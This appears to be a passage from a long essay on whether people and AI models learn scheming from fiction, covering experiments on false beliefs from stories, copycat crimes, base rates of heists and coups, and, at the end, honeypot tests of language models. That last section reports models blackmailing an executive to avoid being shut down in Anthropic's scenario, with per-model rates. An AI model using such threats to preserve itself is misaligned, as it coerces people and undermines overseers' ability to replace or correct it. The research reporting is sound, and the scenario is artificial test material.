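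The last two parts were experiments. In the first, fans of crime series and people who didn't watch them played a murderer cleaning up the scene. In the second, 120 people did the same with a model in a doll's house. Baranowski and colleagues found no sign in either experiment that viewers hid the evidence better than non-viewers. In the doll's house experiment, men did better than women, younger people better than older ones, and more educated people better than less educated ones. People in technical jobs also seemed to have an advantage. Luther adds that the best performers were interested in forensic science but did not watch many forensic shows.

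Baranowski concluded "with relative certainty" that people who watch *CSI* are no better at covering their tracks. That conclusion is a little too strong. If the 120 people had split evenly into viewers and non-viewers, the experiment would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the groups, but only a 19% chance of detecting a fifth of a standard deviation. The result is therefore good evidence against a large benefit but poor evidence against a small one. The viewers had also chosen to watch the show, so if people with less aptitude for such tasks watch more television, that could hide a real benefit.

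The task also differs from what Iago does because it doesn't involve a victim who could become suspicious or ask questions. This should have made it easier to learn from television. A lie can work in a script because the author makes the victim believe it, but wiping away fingerprints doesn't require a cooperative victim, so its success depends much less on the author.

Records of real crimes also show little sign of such learning. *Modus Operandi in Sexual Assaults of Female Strangers Does Not Change* (Beauregard, Chopin and Andresen, 2022) tracks 50 features of offenders' behaviour in 2,489 rapes by strangers from a French police database. Some changed significantly between 2003 and 2017, but the overall pattern was fairly stable. Earlier work by Beauregard and others on sexual murderers and stranger rapists in Canada and France found that precautions against detection became more common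 in the 1970s, peaked in the mid-1980s and then levelled off, well before *CSI*. Offenders also don't always use what they know. In a study of 222 serial rapes that Beauregard and colleagues cite, the offender took some forensic precaution in 55.9% of cases, and only a minority did anything about DNA. Police files leave out unreported crimes, so they can't show what the most careful offenders do.

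Television may affect confidence more than skill. In *The Errors are Egregious*, Hans and Parrotta (2021) surveyed students on forensic science courses at two kinds of American university. Students who watched crime series overrated their abilities at the start of the semester, often saying they were moderately or well prepared to analyse blood spatter or collect hair and fibres. Fiction could have this effect by making a job look easy without teaching anyone how to do it. But the researchers used a convenience sample, and beginners may overrate themselves whatever they watch.

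### False facts in stories

There is much stronger evidence that people take beliefs from fiction. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories that mentioned facts about the real world. In an example of the method from *Facts from Fiction* (Houts, 2021), a character might say that he sailed across the Pacific, the largest ocean. In another version he calls the Atlantic the largest, and in a neutral version he says only that he crossed the largest ocean. The participants then did an unrelated task and took a general-knowledge test that included a question about the largest ocean.

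People who had read the false version were more likely to give the false answer, whether the fact was well known or obscure. Repeated reading strengthened the effect. They knew they were using the stories, but reading also made them more likely to believe they had known the "facts" before the experiment, including false ones that people rarely give without having read the story.

*Credible narrators and misinformed readers* (2023) shows roughly how large the effect is. In its first experiment, 72 undergraduates read two stories containing a total of 24 facts. The test instructions told the students not to guess.

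| How the story put the fact | Gave the false answer | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely | 36.5% | 21.2% |
| Without the answer | 4.6% | 30.6% |
| Correctly | 3.5% | 51.4% |

Readers gave the false answer about eight times as often after the false stories as after the neutral ones. They also gave the correct answer about a third less often, so some readers did not use knowledge that they would otherwise have used.

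The experiment also varied the narrator's reliability. Readers repeated 40.6% of the errors when the narrator was reliable and 32.3% when she was unreliable. The gap came mostly from a story in which the reliable narrator was a studious medical student and the unreliable one a careless student. In the other story, where the narrator was either thoughtful and kind or an oddball, the gap was only 2.8 percentage points. The experiment had too few data to compare the two stories properly, but a second one, with 52 students, varied the narrator's expertise and found a larger gap, 53.4% against 39.4%.

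If expertise matters more than good character, readers may not be very wary of a fictional mastermind. He lies to the other characters, but the author presents him as highly skilled, and the audience often hears his plans directly from him. This is a guess, because the narrators in these experiments were not villains and the facts were unrelated to schemes.

Marsh and Fazio, in *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), found that students who had been told about errors in the stories they read relied on those errors just as much as students who had not been told. Simplifying the stories to the reading level of an eleven- or twelve-year-old freed up attention for checking, but the students didn't use it for that. The only thing that helped was having them press a key whenever they noticed an error. Even then, they later repeated 5% of the errors they had caught, according to Dreyer (2013) in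 *Research Bulletin*.

In an experiment described in The Conversation's *Writing's power to deceive*, readers took a test two weeks before reading some stories and again afterwards. Although the researchers had told them the stories would contain false information, readers got questions wrong that they had answered correctly the first time, including some they had been most confident about. When Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic Effects of Drawing Attention to Story Errors*, printed some phrases in red so that readers would know what to check, readers became more likely to repeat the errors.

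More specific warnings do work. Andrew Butler and colleagues (2009) had students study accurate history texts and watch clips from popular films about the same events. A week later, the students remembered the texts better where the film had agreed with them. Where the film had contradicted the text, they often attributed the film's version to the text, in some cases about half the time. A general warning about inaccuracies did little, but telling students exactly what the film had got wrong greatly reduced the errors. For someone who learns about schemes from fiction, the equivalent would be a note saying, for example, that Emilia would realistically have spoken up in the third act of Othello, but thrillers don't come with such notes.

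People seem to take in information from films and novels without much checking, which makes fiction both useful and risky in teaching. *Using Fictional Sources in the Classroom* (Marsh, Butler and Umanath, 2012) cites laboratory and classroom evidence that fiction helps students learn accurate information, but they can also learn the author's mistakes.

### What readers discount

The strongest objection to the five-step argument was that a competent learner would keep separate dynamics for fiction and real life. People do this to some extent. David Rapp and colleagues (2014) planted false statements in realistic stories and in fantasy or science fiction, and readers used fewer of those from the unrealistic stories. Readers also resist claims that are implausible in themselves. Houts describes an experiment by Hinze and colleagues (2014) in which readers were fairly willing to accept that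 Abraham Lincoln was assassinated by Lee Oswald, who did assassinate a different president, but were less likely to repeat that Andrew Johnson was the assassin.

Readers filter what they learn from fiction by plausibility, and authors try to make contrivances seem plausible. A reader of *Othello* won't come away believing in magic handkerchiefs, although Othello says there is magic in the weave, but will much more easily accept that a jealous man would take a handkerchief as proof. Realistic thrillers should therefore mislead people about how well schemes work more than fantasy does, even if their plots depend on just as much luck.

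The evidence on familiar settings is less consistent. Deborah Prentice, Richard Gerrig and Daniel Bailis (1997) gave students a story set either at their own university or at another one. Its characters made false claims, such as that mental illness is contagious. Students who read about the other university became more inclined to believe these claims, while those who read about their own were more resistant. When Wheeler, Green and Brock (1999) repeated the experiment, the stories again changed beliefs, but students who knew the setting were not clearly more resistant. Knowing a story's setting may not be enough to make readers check its claims.

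Calling a story fiction also does not seem to make readers more careful. Strange and Leung (1999) found that a narrative was as persuasive when they labelled it fiction as when they labelled it news. Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017), in *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, told 1,742 online readers that a short story was based on either true or invented events and found no difference in how they read it. They did not test whether the readers later believed what was in the story.

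However, people don't come to believe everything they see in fiction. Researchers in Austria had suggested that heavy television viewers wrongly believed their country had the death penalty because they watched so many American crime series. In *Does Really One in Ten Believe Capital Punishment Exists*, a preregistered replication, regular viewers of those series did no worse than other people on questions about the death penalty.

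All of this concerns facts that someone could look up, but a person who imitates schemers needs to know how people behave, such as how often they believe a slander or fail to report a stranger. Shanahan and Morgan (1999) come closer. They report that watching violence on television can make people more afraid of becoming victims, and that fear involves a belief about how others behave. It is hard to say whether beliefs about deception would be easier or harder to distort than beliefs about oceans. Everyone has long experience of small lies and of being caught in them, which should make false beliefs about deception less likely. But hardly anyone has seen a real poisoning plot or coup, so fiction may supply most of the examples a person knows.

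### When detail makes a plan seem likelier

A story can also mislead people about a plan's chances without stating anything false, because detail is persuasive. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) studied this with problems based on a simple rule. The probability that two things are both true can never be higher than the probability that one of them is:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable than the first, but 85% of the students chose it.

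Another problem was closer to a plot. The police are investigating Mr. P., an importer with a conviction for smuggling. Some students judged how likely the police were to conclude that he had killed one of his employees. Others judged how likely the police were to conclude that he had killed one of his employees *to prevent him from talking to the police*. The students ranked the version with the motive higher, even though it excludes killings for any other reason.

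Experts did the same. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professionals for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The geometric mean of their answers was 0.14%. A second group, asked for the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations, gave a mean of 0.47%, more than three times as high. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the break. Similarly, each step of the Joker's plan to get himself arrested makes success less likely but easier to picture. The effect also matters for people who use detailed scenarios to argue about the future of AI.

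The main criticism of these results is that people may understand the wording differently than the researchers intended. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer (1999) argue that "probable" often means something like plausible or believable in ordinary speech, so choosing the feminist bank teller may be a sensible answer to the question as people understood it. A reader may also take "bank teller", next to "bank teller and feminist", to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist.

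Tversky and Kahneman had tried to rule out both readings. When they changed the simpler option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still made the mistake. When they asked people which statement they would rather bet on, 56% made it. Both figures are well below 85%, so the wording probably explains part of the effect. In a problem about heart attacks, asking how many men in a survey fitted each description also reduced the share who made the mistake, from 65% to 25%. The disagreement led to a joint experiment by Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001). Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated it and concluded that neither asking for frequencies nor removing the ambiguity eliminates the bias when it occurs.

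The forecasters' answers are harder to explain as a misunderstanding, because each group saw only one of the two statements. But that also means no individual forecaster contradicted himself, and the comparison doesn't show which group's average was closer to the right one. Perhaps the first group's estimate was too low because its members hadn't thought of an invasion. A detailed story can make people overrate a danger, but it can also remind them of one they had overlooked.

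Either way, anyone judging a fictional plan can correct for the effect by estimating the probability of each step separately and multiplying them. The heart attack result suggests it would help to ask how many out of a hundred such attempts would get past each step. This removes the appeal of the detail but doesn't correct errors in the individual estimates, which may also come from fiction.

### Skill with people

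Schemers like Iago depend above all on understanding other people, and fiction may help with this a little. Wimmer (2026) writes that decades of research indicate fictional narratives can improve readers' social-cognitive abilities, including empathy. David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir (2018) combined 14 experiments on reading fiction and found an average benefit of about 0.15 standard deviations over reading nonfiction or nothing. The doll's house experiment could not have reliably detected an effect this small. A common test in this field asks people to name the emotion in a photograph of someone's eyes. Someone who improves at this test may notice slightly sooner that a listener is jealous, but still won't know whether the listener will act on a lie or ask Cassio about it.

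None of these experiments directly tested whether people learn to scheme from fiction. A direct test would randomly assign people to read about a successful deception, then have them try it on someone who was free to check the story, refuse or tell others. The experiments give good reason to think that people pick up beliefs from fiction, often without noticing, but hardly any reason to think that they pick up usable skills. They also did not test whether stories make people more willing to try a scheme. The evidence for that comes mostly from records of people who did try, including interrogators who copied what they had seen on television.

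## People who copied fictional schemes, and how real schemes fare

People who copy a fictional scheme act against real targets and face real penalties, which a laboratory study can't reproduce. Their cases are useful mainly for learning what each person took from the story, what he changed, and what decided the outcome. The cases aren't evidence of how often copying works, because most came to light only through an arrest.

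### The Qantas extortion

On 26 May 1971, a man calling himself Mr Brown phoned the Australian airline Qantas about a Boeing 707 that had just left Sydney for Hong Kong. He said it carried a bomb that would explode when the plane descended to a certain height, and he wanted $500,000 to reveal where the bomb was. *Inside the Qantas bomb hoax, based on a Hollywood film* (2024) traces the idea to *The Doomsday Flight*, a 1966 American thriller shown on Sydney television a few weeks before the call.

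Mr Brown was Peter Macari, a labourer. He copied the film's threat but left out the most difficult part, putting a bomb on the aircraft. To make the lie credible, he told the airline where to find a bomb identical to the one he claimed was on board, in a locker at Sydney airport, according to *Qantas bomb hoax*, a catalogue entry from Australia's national film and sound archive (NFSA). The crew pulled out panels and searched the whole aircraft, as Obituaries Australia recounts in its life of the pilot, and told passengers only that they were looking for an object. The aircraft circled for more than five hours, and Qantas paid when fuel ran low.

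The scriptwriter's threat worked outside the film because it works even on a careful target. Othello could have exposed Iago's lie by asking Cassio one question, but a crew that searches an aircraft in flight and finds no bomb still can't be sure there isn't one. The ransom came to about $3,900 for each of the 128 people on board, so paying made sense even if the airline thought Macari was very probably bluffing.

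Keeping the money was harder. Police arrested Macari and his accomplice, Raymond Poynting, that August. London Air Travel's *The 1971 Qantas Bomb Hoax* (2020) reports that police found $138,240 behind a bricked-up fireplace in an empty butcher's shop and that another $137,000 turned up in 1973. About $225,000 is still missing. Both men pleaded guilty. Macari served nine years of a 15-year sentence, and Australia then deported him to England.

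Refused Classification's *Censorship of Skyjacked (1972)*, a history of film censorship, quotes reports from the *Sydney Morning Herald* that August linking the film to two further extortion attempts. In one, a British jumbo jet with 380 passengers landed at Denver after someone reported a high-altitude bomb on board. The film's pilot also lands at Denver, because the airport is too high up for the bomb to go off. Whether or not the real crew had the film in mind, anyone who had seen it knew both the threat and how to defeat it. Rod Serling, who wrote the script, said he felt "hellishly guilty" and would not blame a country that banned the film.

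The targets of a scheme taken from a popular film may therefore have seen the film too, which is a weakness the film can't show. In the formal model, the dynamics change once the plan is well known, so Macari benefited from going first.

### The bank teller who wanted to be Steve McQueen

Theodore Conrad was 20 and worked in the vault of a bank in Cleveland, Ohio. In 1968 he became obsessed with *The Thomas Crown Affair*, in which Steve McQueen plays a rich businessman who has a Boston bank robbed for sport. On Friday 11 July 1969, Conrad left work with a paper bag that held whiskey, cigarettes and, investigators believe, $215,000. The bank noticed the money was missing on Monday, when he didn't come in.

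In the film, Crown recruits a group of strangers for an armed robbery and stays away from the scene. Conrad used none of this. His job was to package cash and deliver it to tellers and branches, so he already had access to the money and didn't need guns to get it. *Most wanted mystery solved* (Anchorage Daily News, 2021) reports that he did copy the sports car, the expensive gin, and the showing off at golf and billiards from McQueen's character. He also shoplifted to prove that he could. The film seems to have influenced the kind of person he wanted to be, while his plan came from his knowledge of the bank's routine.

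The plan had few steps, and it depended on nobody looking in the bag or counting the money before Monday. Conrad had pointed out to friends that a theft on a Friday would give him a two-day start. His supervisor happened to be away for surgery.

Conrad carelessly told several friends how easy the theft would be, and on the day he telephoned one of them to say he was about to do it. That should have ruined him, but the friend didn't believe him. A critic would call this contrived in a novel, yet real people sometimes do behave like cooperative victims. Conrad had no way to know that his friend would.

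He was never arrested. He moved to the Boston area, near where the film was shot, and lived there as Thomas Randele, selling cars and teaching golf. The money didn't last, and he filed for bankruptcy in 2014 (CNN, 2021). Shortly before he died in May 2021, he admitted who he was, and the US Marshals confirmed it that November. His theft succeeded in that he stayed free for 52 years, but he spent those years hiding from everyone he had known.

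### The robbers who admired *The Town*

The best evidence that a film changed how people committed a crime comes from the Second Circuit's judgment in *United States v. Monsalvatge et al* (2017). It covers two armed robberies of check-cashing shops in Queens, New York, one before and one after the release of *The Town*, a 2010 film about Boston bank robbers.

The first robbery, in February 2010, lasted about half an hour and went badly. One man came in through the ceiling, then left the secure area to confer with an accomplice, and the door locked behind him. The cashier refused to let him back in, so he came through the ceiling again. The cashier also didn't know the combination to the safe. A second robber tried to pass a gun through the slot in the teller's window, but it didn't fit. The men left with $44,039.

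Two years later, three robbers in police jackets and lifelike masks stopped a teller as she arrived for work at another branch. One of them showed her a photograph of her house. The teller inside opened the door, and the robbers emptied the safe, tried to destroy traces of their DNA, and left with $200,755. A defence lawyer said the whole robbery took three minutes.

| In *The Town* | In the 2012 robbery |
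|---|---|
| Robbers disguise themselves as police | Police-style jackets and badges, which the teller took to be real |
| Masks of elderly nuns | Lifelike masks of ordinary men |
| A robber recites employees' home addresses and says there are men outside | A photograph of the teller's house, with nobody outside it |
| Robbers destroy DNA traces | The same |
| Assault rifles | Pistols |

Akeem Monsalvatge, one of the three men convicted, had ordered a custom T-shirt showing a robber in one of the nun masks. The appeals court concluded that nearly every distinctive feature of the second robbery could be traced to the film. Some caution is needed, because the prosecutors had an interest in the comparison, which helped them argue that the same men had committed two very different robberies. One of the three judges thought the jury should not have seen clips from the film, although she agreed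 that the error was harmless, according to the law firm Patterson Belknap's commentary, *Divided Panel Debates a Jury's Ability to Resist the Persuasive Power*. Monsalvatge may also have learned from his own arrest. By March 2012, police had arrested him for the first robbery and told him they had found his DNA there.

A lawyer for Derrick Dunkley, another defendant, ridiculed the idea that a film could turn bunglers into experts. By that logic, he told the jury, anyone could watch a film about brain surgery and operate on Saturday. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because frightening a teller takes much less skill than brain surgery and the robbers had spent months preparing. Their takings rose more than fourfold, and this is the clearest case on record of fictional methods apparently helping someone who used them. The robbers borrowed mostly disguise and intimidation, which work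 on a real teller for much the same reasons as on a fictional one.

The film did not help the robbers with what came before and after the robbery. They had bought the masks from a manufacturer that could identify them, and Edward Byam, the third defendant, had written to say he was "extremely pleased" with them. Someone had ordered the jackets online for delivery to Dunkley's home. One of the robbers dropped the photograph of the teller's house, and the stamp on the back led investigators to a pharmacy near Byam's flat. A customer called "Byam, E." had placed the order there, and a camera had recorded Byam at the photograph counter. After the robbery, the men deposited large amounts of cash in their bank accounts and bought luxury goods.

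Almost everything they copied left a record of a purchase. Stories usually leave out how characters buy their supplies. These men took precautions against the kind of evidence film detectives look for, but left plenty of ordinary evidence. The trial judge sentenced each of them to 32 years. The appeals court later reversed Dunkley's convictions for the 2010 robbery and ordered that he be resentenced.

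### *Money Heist* and the appeal of a good story

In the Spanish series *Money Heist*, robbers take over the Royal Mint, print their own banknotes and leave with 2.4 billion euros. Newspapers regularly report that the series has inspired real thieves. These reports are weaker evidence than the Queens judgment because most of them rely on what suspects told the police.

Daily Sabah (2018) reported the arrest of five young people in Turkey who said the Spanish television series gave them the idea to wear masks and gloves, change shoes and use stolen number plates. They already had records for 60 thefts between them, including 32 for a 17-year-old. The series may have influenced their methods, but it did not make them thieves, and thieves wore gloves long before it aired.

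Police arrested six men over the October 2024 theft of 17 kilograms of gold from a bank in the Indian state of Karnataka. The New Indian Express's *Inspired by 'Money Heist', gang robs bank, held* (2025) says the men had watched the series and YouTube videos and planned for six months. The alleged leader wanted to expand his bakery and chose a bank that had refused him a loan. Police recovered the gold from a well in a neighbouring state. These are allegations from the time of the arrests, not court findings, and they don't show which parts of the plan, if any, came from the series.

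Calling a robbery "inspired by" a series could mean that the series created the wish to rob a bank, supplied a method, or only gave people who were going to steal anyway a costume and something to tell the police. A link to a series also makes a better headline than an ordinary motive such as a refused bakery loan.

### Interrogators and *24*

The American series *24*, which began in 2001, follows Jack Bauer, a counter-terrorism agent who repeatedly tortures suspects to stop an imminent attack. The torture usually works, and quickly. Jane Mayer reported in *Whatever It Takes* (*The New Yorker*, 2007) that the dean of the US military academy at West Point, worried about the programme's effect on cadets, had visited its makers with experienced interrogators to ask them to stop portraying torture this way. Tony Lagouranis, a former army interrogator in Iraq, told Mayer that soldiers there watched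 such programmes and then copied them in the interrogation booth. In *Torture Team* (2008), the lawyer Philippe Sands quotes a military lawyer at Guantánamo who said Bauer had given people there "lots of ideas".

A few people's recollections can't show how many interrogators copied the series or what they would have done without it. The attacks of September 2001 and the policies of the interrogators' superiors were probably stronger influences. But the witnesses were close to the events, and they describe a change in what people were willing to try.

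The US Senate Intelligence Committee published a summary of its investigation of the CIA's interrogation programme in December 2014. It concluded that the agency's harsh techniques were not an effective way to get intelligence or cooperation. Some detainees gave false information when subjected to the techniques, and seven of the 39 known to have undergone them produced no intelligence while in CIA custody. The CIA and the committee's Republican minority disputed parts of the findings, including the claim that the techniques had not produced valuable information.

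The committee's findings are relevant to *24* only because both concern the belief that enough pain reliably produces the truth. The CIA had based its techniques on a military programme that trains American personnel to withstand capture, not on the series, and the soldiers Lagouranis described belonged to a different organisation.

An author makes that belief come true by making sure that Bauer has the right man, that the man knows the answer, and that his answer is correct. A real interrogator may be wrong about all of this without finding out. Someone who tries a bad bank robbery usually learns quickly that it was bad, but someone who tortures a prisoner gets an answer either way, and a false one may not be discovered for weeks, if anyone checks it at all. Trial and error is therefore a poor way to correct false expectations about torture that come from stories.

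### Novels with researched methods

Some fictional methods are real. In Frederick Forsyth's *The Day of the Jackal* (1971), an assassin hired to kill the French president Charles de Gaulle obtains a genuine British passport in the name of a child who died long ago. Forsyth, a former journalist, had researched this method. It worked outside the novel too, because the British offices concerned did not compare their records of births and deaths.

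Others exploited the same weakness. In 1974 the British politician John Stonehouse faked his own drowning and travelled on a passport in the name of a dead constituent. It is uncertain how much Forsyth influenced him. Undercover police officers in London also took the identities of dead children, as a police inquiry, Operation Herne, confirmed in 2013. According to press reports, officers called the search for a suitable child the "Jackal run". The authorities have since tightened the checks.

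Stonehouse's method of getting a passport worked, but it left other problems unsolved. He used the passport to reach Australia, where a bank employee in Melbourne became suspicious of how he was moving money. Police arrested him about five weeks after he disappeared. They had wondered at first whether he was Lord Lucan, an English aristocrat then wanted for murder.

The novel's ending was also unusually constrained, because de Gaulle had died at home in 1970 and every reader knew the assassin would fail. Forsyth has him miss because de Gaulle bends forward at the last moment. Forsyth used a real method but contrived its failure, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement, so a reader who judged the passport trick by the plot's outcome would have underestimated it.

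Forsyth's *The Dogs of War* (1974) is harder to classify. In the novel, a British mining baron hires mercenaries to overthrow the government of a small African country and get control of its platinum. Zuckerman (2006), in *Understanding the Wonga Coup*, points out that two real plots against Equatorial Guinea, in 1973 and 2004, had roughly the same story. The journalist Adam Roberts, whose book *The Wonga Coup* is the main account of the 2004 plot, connects Forsyth himself with the 1973 plot. Salon's review of the book (2006) says Forsyth wanted to free the country from a horrifically cruel dictator.

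The 1973 plotters got no further than the Canary Islands, but in the novel the mercenaries land and take the palace. If Forsyth drew on the real attempt, he kept much of the preparation and changed the result, so later readers found accurate details in the story of a success that never happened. A reader who checks those details and finds them correct has less reason to doubt the ending.

Simon Mann, a former British special forces officer, led the 2004 attempt. KSMU's *The Gang That Couldn't Coup Straight* (2006) describes a plan to fly about 100 soldiers from South Africa and collect most of their weapons in Zimbabwe. Police arrested them there. Sengupta reports in *An African adventure* that the operation collapsed as it was getting under way, amid charges of betrayal. A court in Equatorial Guinea later sentenced Mann to 34 years in prison (PBS, 2011), but the president pardoned him in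 2009.

None of the plotters is on record as saying that Mann copied Forsyth. Salon notes only that mercenaries in Africa carry novels like *The Dogs of War*, sometimes as playbooks. The resemblance could equally arise because the novel drew on an earlier real plot, or because there are few ways to invade a small country.

The size of the group may have mattered more than what its members had read. Suppose each person who knows about a plan has a 2% chance of giving it away. With six people, the chance of a leak is about 11%, but with 100 people it is about 87%. In a novel, 100 mercenaries can keep a secret simply because the author writes it that way.

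### How often real schemes succeed

A base rate is how often something succeeds across all known cases of its kind. Groups of researchers have compiled base rates for several kinds of scheme, though each group defined success differently.

*The Perfect Heist* (Lafleur, Purvis and colleagues, 2015) examines 23 thefts and attempted thefts of cash, gems, gold and art. The team worked mainly at Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the American nuclear weapons programme. Attacks on nuclear materials are too rare to study directly, so the team looked at other well-guarded valuables, according to *Sandia report draws lessons learned from ‘perfect heists’ for national security*.

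To study ordinary bank robbery, the economists Barry Reilly, Neil Rickman and Robert Witt spent months negotiating for confidential records of 364 British robberies between 2005 and 2008, according to Scientific American's *The Return on the Average Bank Robbery Is “Rubbish”*. For *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compiled data on attempts to assassinate national leaders. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne compiled data on coup attempts for *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011).

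| Scheme | Known attempts | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-value heists | 23 | The thieves removed valuables | 78% |
| British bank robberies, 2005–2008 | 364 | The robbers got any money | About 67% |
| Assassination attempts on national leaders, 1875–2004 | 298 | The leader died | 20% |
| Coup attempts, 1950–2010 | 457 | The plotters held power for at least a week | 50% |

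Powell and Thyne have kept their list of coup attempts up to date, and the success rate has barely changed. By 2023 the list included 220 attempts in Africa, of which 109 had succeeded.

These rates are higher than one might expect from the sceptical argument about fictional villains. Real schemes succeed fairly often, and coups succeed about half the time. But the figures measure only whether the plotters achieved their immediate aim. A robber who gets the money and goes to prison a month later counts as a success in this table, and Macari would count as one too.

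Even a successful bank robbery may bring in only a modest sum. University of Sussex's *Robbing banks does pay* (2012) gives the average haul as £20,331, with a third of robberies yielding nothing. Gill's *Banks* (2012) puts this at £12,706.60 per person per raid. According to Discover's *Put Down the Gun*, a robber would need two raids a year to earn an average British income. If the risk of capture were one in five per raid, he would have about a 49% chance of being caught within three raids, the number needed to earn a year and a half of average pay.

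Gill also mentions that average losses are too small to justify banks spending £4,500 per cashier position on rising security screens. A film audience would take the missing screens for lazy writing, even though a real bank may have calculated that they aren't worth the cost.

Jones and Olken found that chance matters even in serious assassination attempts. They compared leaders who died with leaders who narrowly survived, reasoning that small accidents often decide the outcome. In one of their examples, a bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall in 1939, 13 minutes after Hitler had left earlier than expected. The would-be assassin had prepared for months but could not control when Hitler left.

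### What the successful schemes had in common

The heists in the Sandia study succeeded with little of the cleverness seen in films. Lafleur and colleagues found that none of the creative ways around security relied much on advanced technology, and that the deceptions tended to be simple. The thieves spent a median of about $750. They commonly took about three months to prepare, and in a few cases more than two years, and most made at least one practice or reconnaissance trip. The thieves who emptied a vault in Antwerp in 2003 had placed a man in the building as a tenant more than two years earlier.

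Heists with a known or suspected insider outnumbered the others six to one, but in an older RAND study of 121 mostly smaller crimes, the two groups were nearly equal in number. Conrad was also an insider, which helped him more than anything in *The Thomas Crown Affair* did.

The most common type of insider, 11 of the 27 that the team identified, was an employee acting under threat, often to his own life or his family's. This is the closest real equivalent of the cooperative victim, though these employees were coerced, while a fictional guard cooperates because the author has him believe a lie. After a robbery in Belfast in 2004, a judge remarked that it wasn't like the movies, where you need dynamite. The bank's assistant manager replied, "You just need to take someone's wife away from them." The threat in the Queens robbery, which was borrowed from a film, was of this kind.

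Real plans also survived surprises. At least 13 of the 23 heists ran into events that forced the thieves to change their plans, and only five failed. During a robbery in Knightsbridge in London, the leader radioed his accomplices and got no answer because they had tuned to the wrong channel, so he walked outside and fetched them. At the Brink's-Mat depot near Heathrow airport, a terrified employee couldn't remember the combinations to the inner vaults, but by luck the outer vault contained gold worth $86 million at 2012 prices.

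Other people caused most of the failures. Police learned of two of the plans well in advance and were waiting. Armed guards fought off an attack on a gold shipment in Tanzania, and a bank manager in New York alerted a colleague with a disguised telephone message. The fifth plan, an attempt to transfer about $480 million from a London bank by computer, failed because the thieves filled in a form incorrectly.

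Coups depend even more on insiders. Powell and Thyne count only attempts by the military or other elites within the state, so the plotters in their data already have rank, soldiers or access. Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), argues that the outcome depends on what other officers expect. Few want to fight for the losing side, so plotters who can persuade the rest of the army that they have already won are likely to win. Senior officers do this more successfully than junior ones because they can summon people and give orders. Their claim can become true if enough people believe it, unlike Iago's story about Desdemona.

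Mann's plot would not count in these data because he was a foreigner bringing hired soldiers from abroad, and police stopped him before the attempt had properly begun. The 50% success rate is therefore a poor guide to the chances of a plan like his, or the one in *The Dogs of War*.

### The missing cases

The known imitators and the known schemes are both biased samples, but in different directions. Police usually identify a crime as a copy after catching someone who mentions a film or turns out to own a T-shirt from it. Suppose 100 people copy a film, police catch 30 of them, and half of those mention it. The public record will then contain 15 copied crimes, all ending in arrest, although 70 of the 100 imitators got away. Conrad is an exception because he got away, but his absence from work on the Monday made him the obvious suspect, and his friends knew about his obsession with the film.

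Suspects may exaggerate a film's influence because doing so makes them look less responsible or more interesting. Others may have copied a story and forgotten where the idea came from. Researchers can't calculate a reliable success rate for imitators from the known cases, even with adjustments.

Studies of spectacular crimes have the opposite problem. Lafleur and colleagues chose heists that appear often in seven published lists of famous ones. They also added five failures that they considered instructive, none of which appears on any of the lists. The 78% success rate in their study is close to the 80% that the naive reader of thrillers inferred from stories in the five-step example. It arises in a similar way, because the people who compile such lists prefer successful heists, so it is not a reliable estimate of how often heists succeed.

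The bank robbery data are better in this respect because the records came from the banks, which know they have been robbed whether or not anyone catches the robber. The lists of coups and assassinations are fairly complete for attempts that happened in public, but they tend to leave out conspiracies that ended earlier, when someone lost his nerve or talked to the police. Counting those would lower the success rates, perhaps by a lot.

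Success rates would be higher if they included schemes that nobody noticed, which are probably most common when the schemer relies only on lies. People notice missing gold or a dead president, but if a man gets a colleague dismissed by slandering him and the employer never finds out, researchers have nothing to count. There is therefore no base rate for plots like Iago's. The rates for heists and coups can't be used instead, because success in those depends so much on force, rank and access to a vault.

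## Tests of language models in written scenarios

Most of the evidence that language models will scheme comes from tests that are short pieces of fiction. Researchers invent an organisation, give it staff and a crisis, and tell the model that it works there. In a honeypot scenario, they make a harmful act available and tempting, and record whether the model commits it. As Shakespeare did for Iago, the researchers decide what the model finds out, what else it could do and how the other characters respond.

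Alexander Pan and colleagues (2023) built an early test of this kind, the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, from 134 text adventure games. The player reads a scene, picks the next action from a list and scores points for achievements. The researchers labelled scenes for harms such as deception and the pursuit of power. Agents they trained to maximise points did more harm than agents that chose at random. Ruthless actions evidently earned more points in many of these games, but only because the games' writers had rewarded them.

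### The 2025 blackmail test

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, created the best-known honeypot scenario and described a first version in its May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the main facts in *Agentic Misalignment*. Anthropic gave the model emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail*.

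In June, Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several companies. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that handles email at an invented company called Summit Bridge. Alex can read the staff's messages and send its own without asking anyone. It learns from the messages that Kyle, the chief technology officer, is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In some versions, Alex's instructions also give it a goal, such as serving American interests, that conflicts with Kyle's plans.

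In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thezvi quotes Aengus Lynch, who led the study, as saying that the team went through hundreds of prompts and had to keep adding detail to get from this premise to blackmail. They made the chief executive unreachable, so Alex could not appeal to him. Other employees had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, which made further argument look pointless, and an imminent deadline meant Alex could not wait. Lynch said each detail helped to funnel the models towards seeing harm as their only option.

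Anthropic's June report gives these rates for the same prompt:

| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
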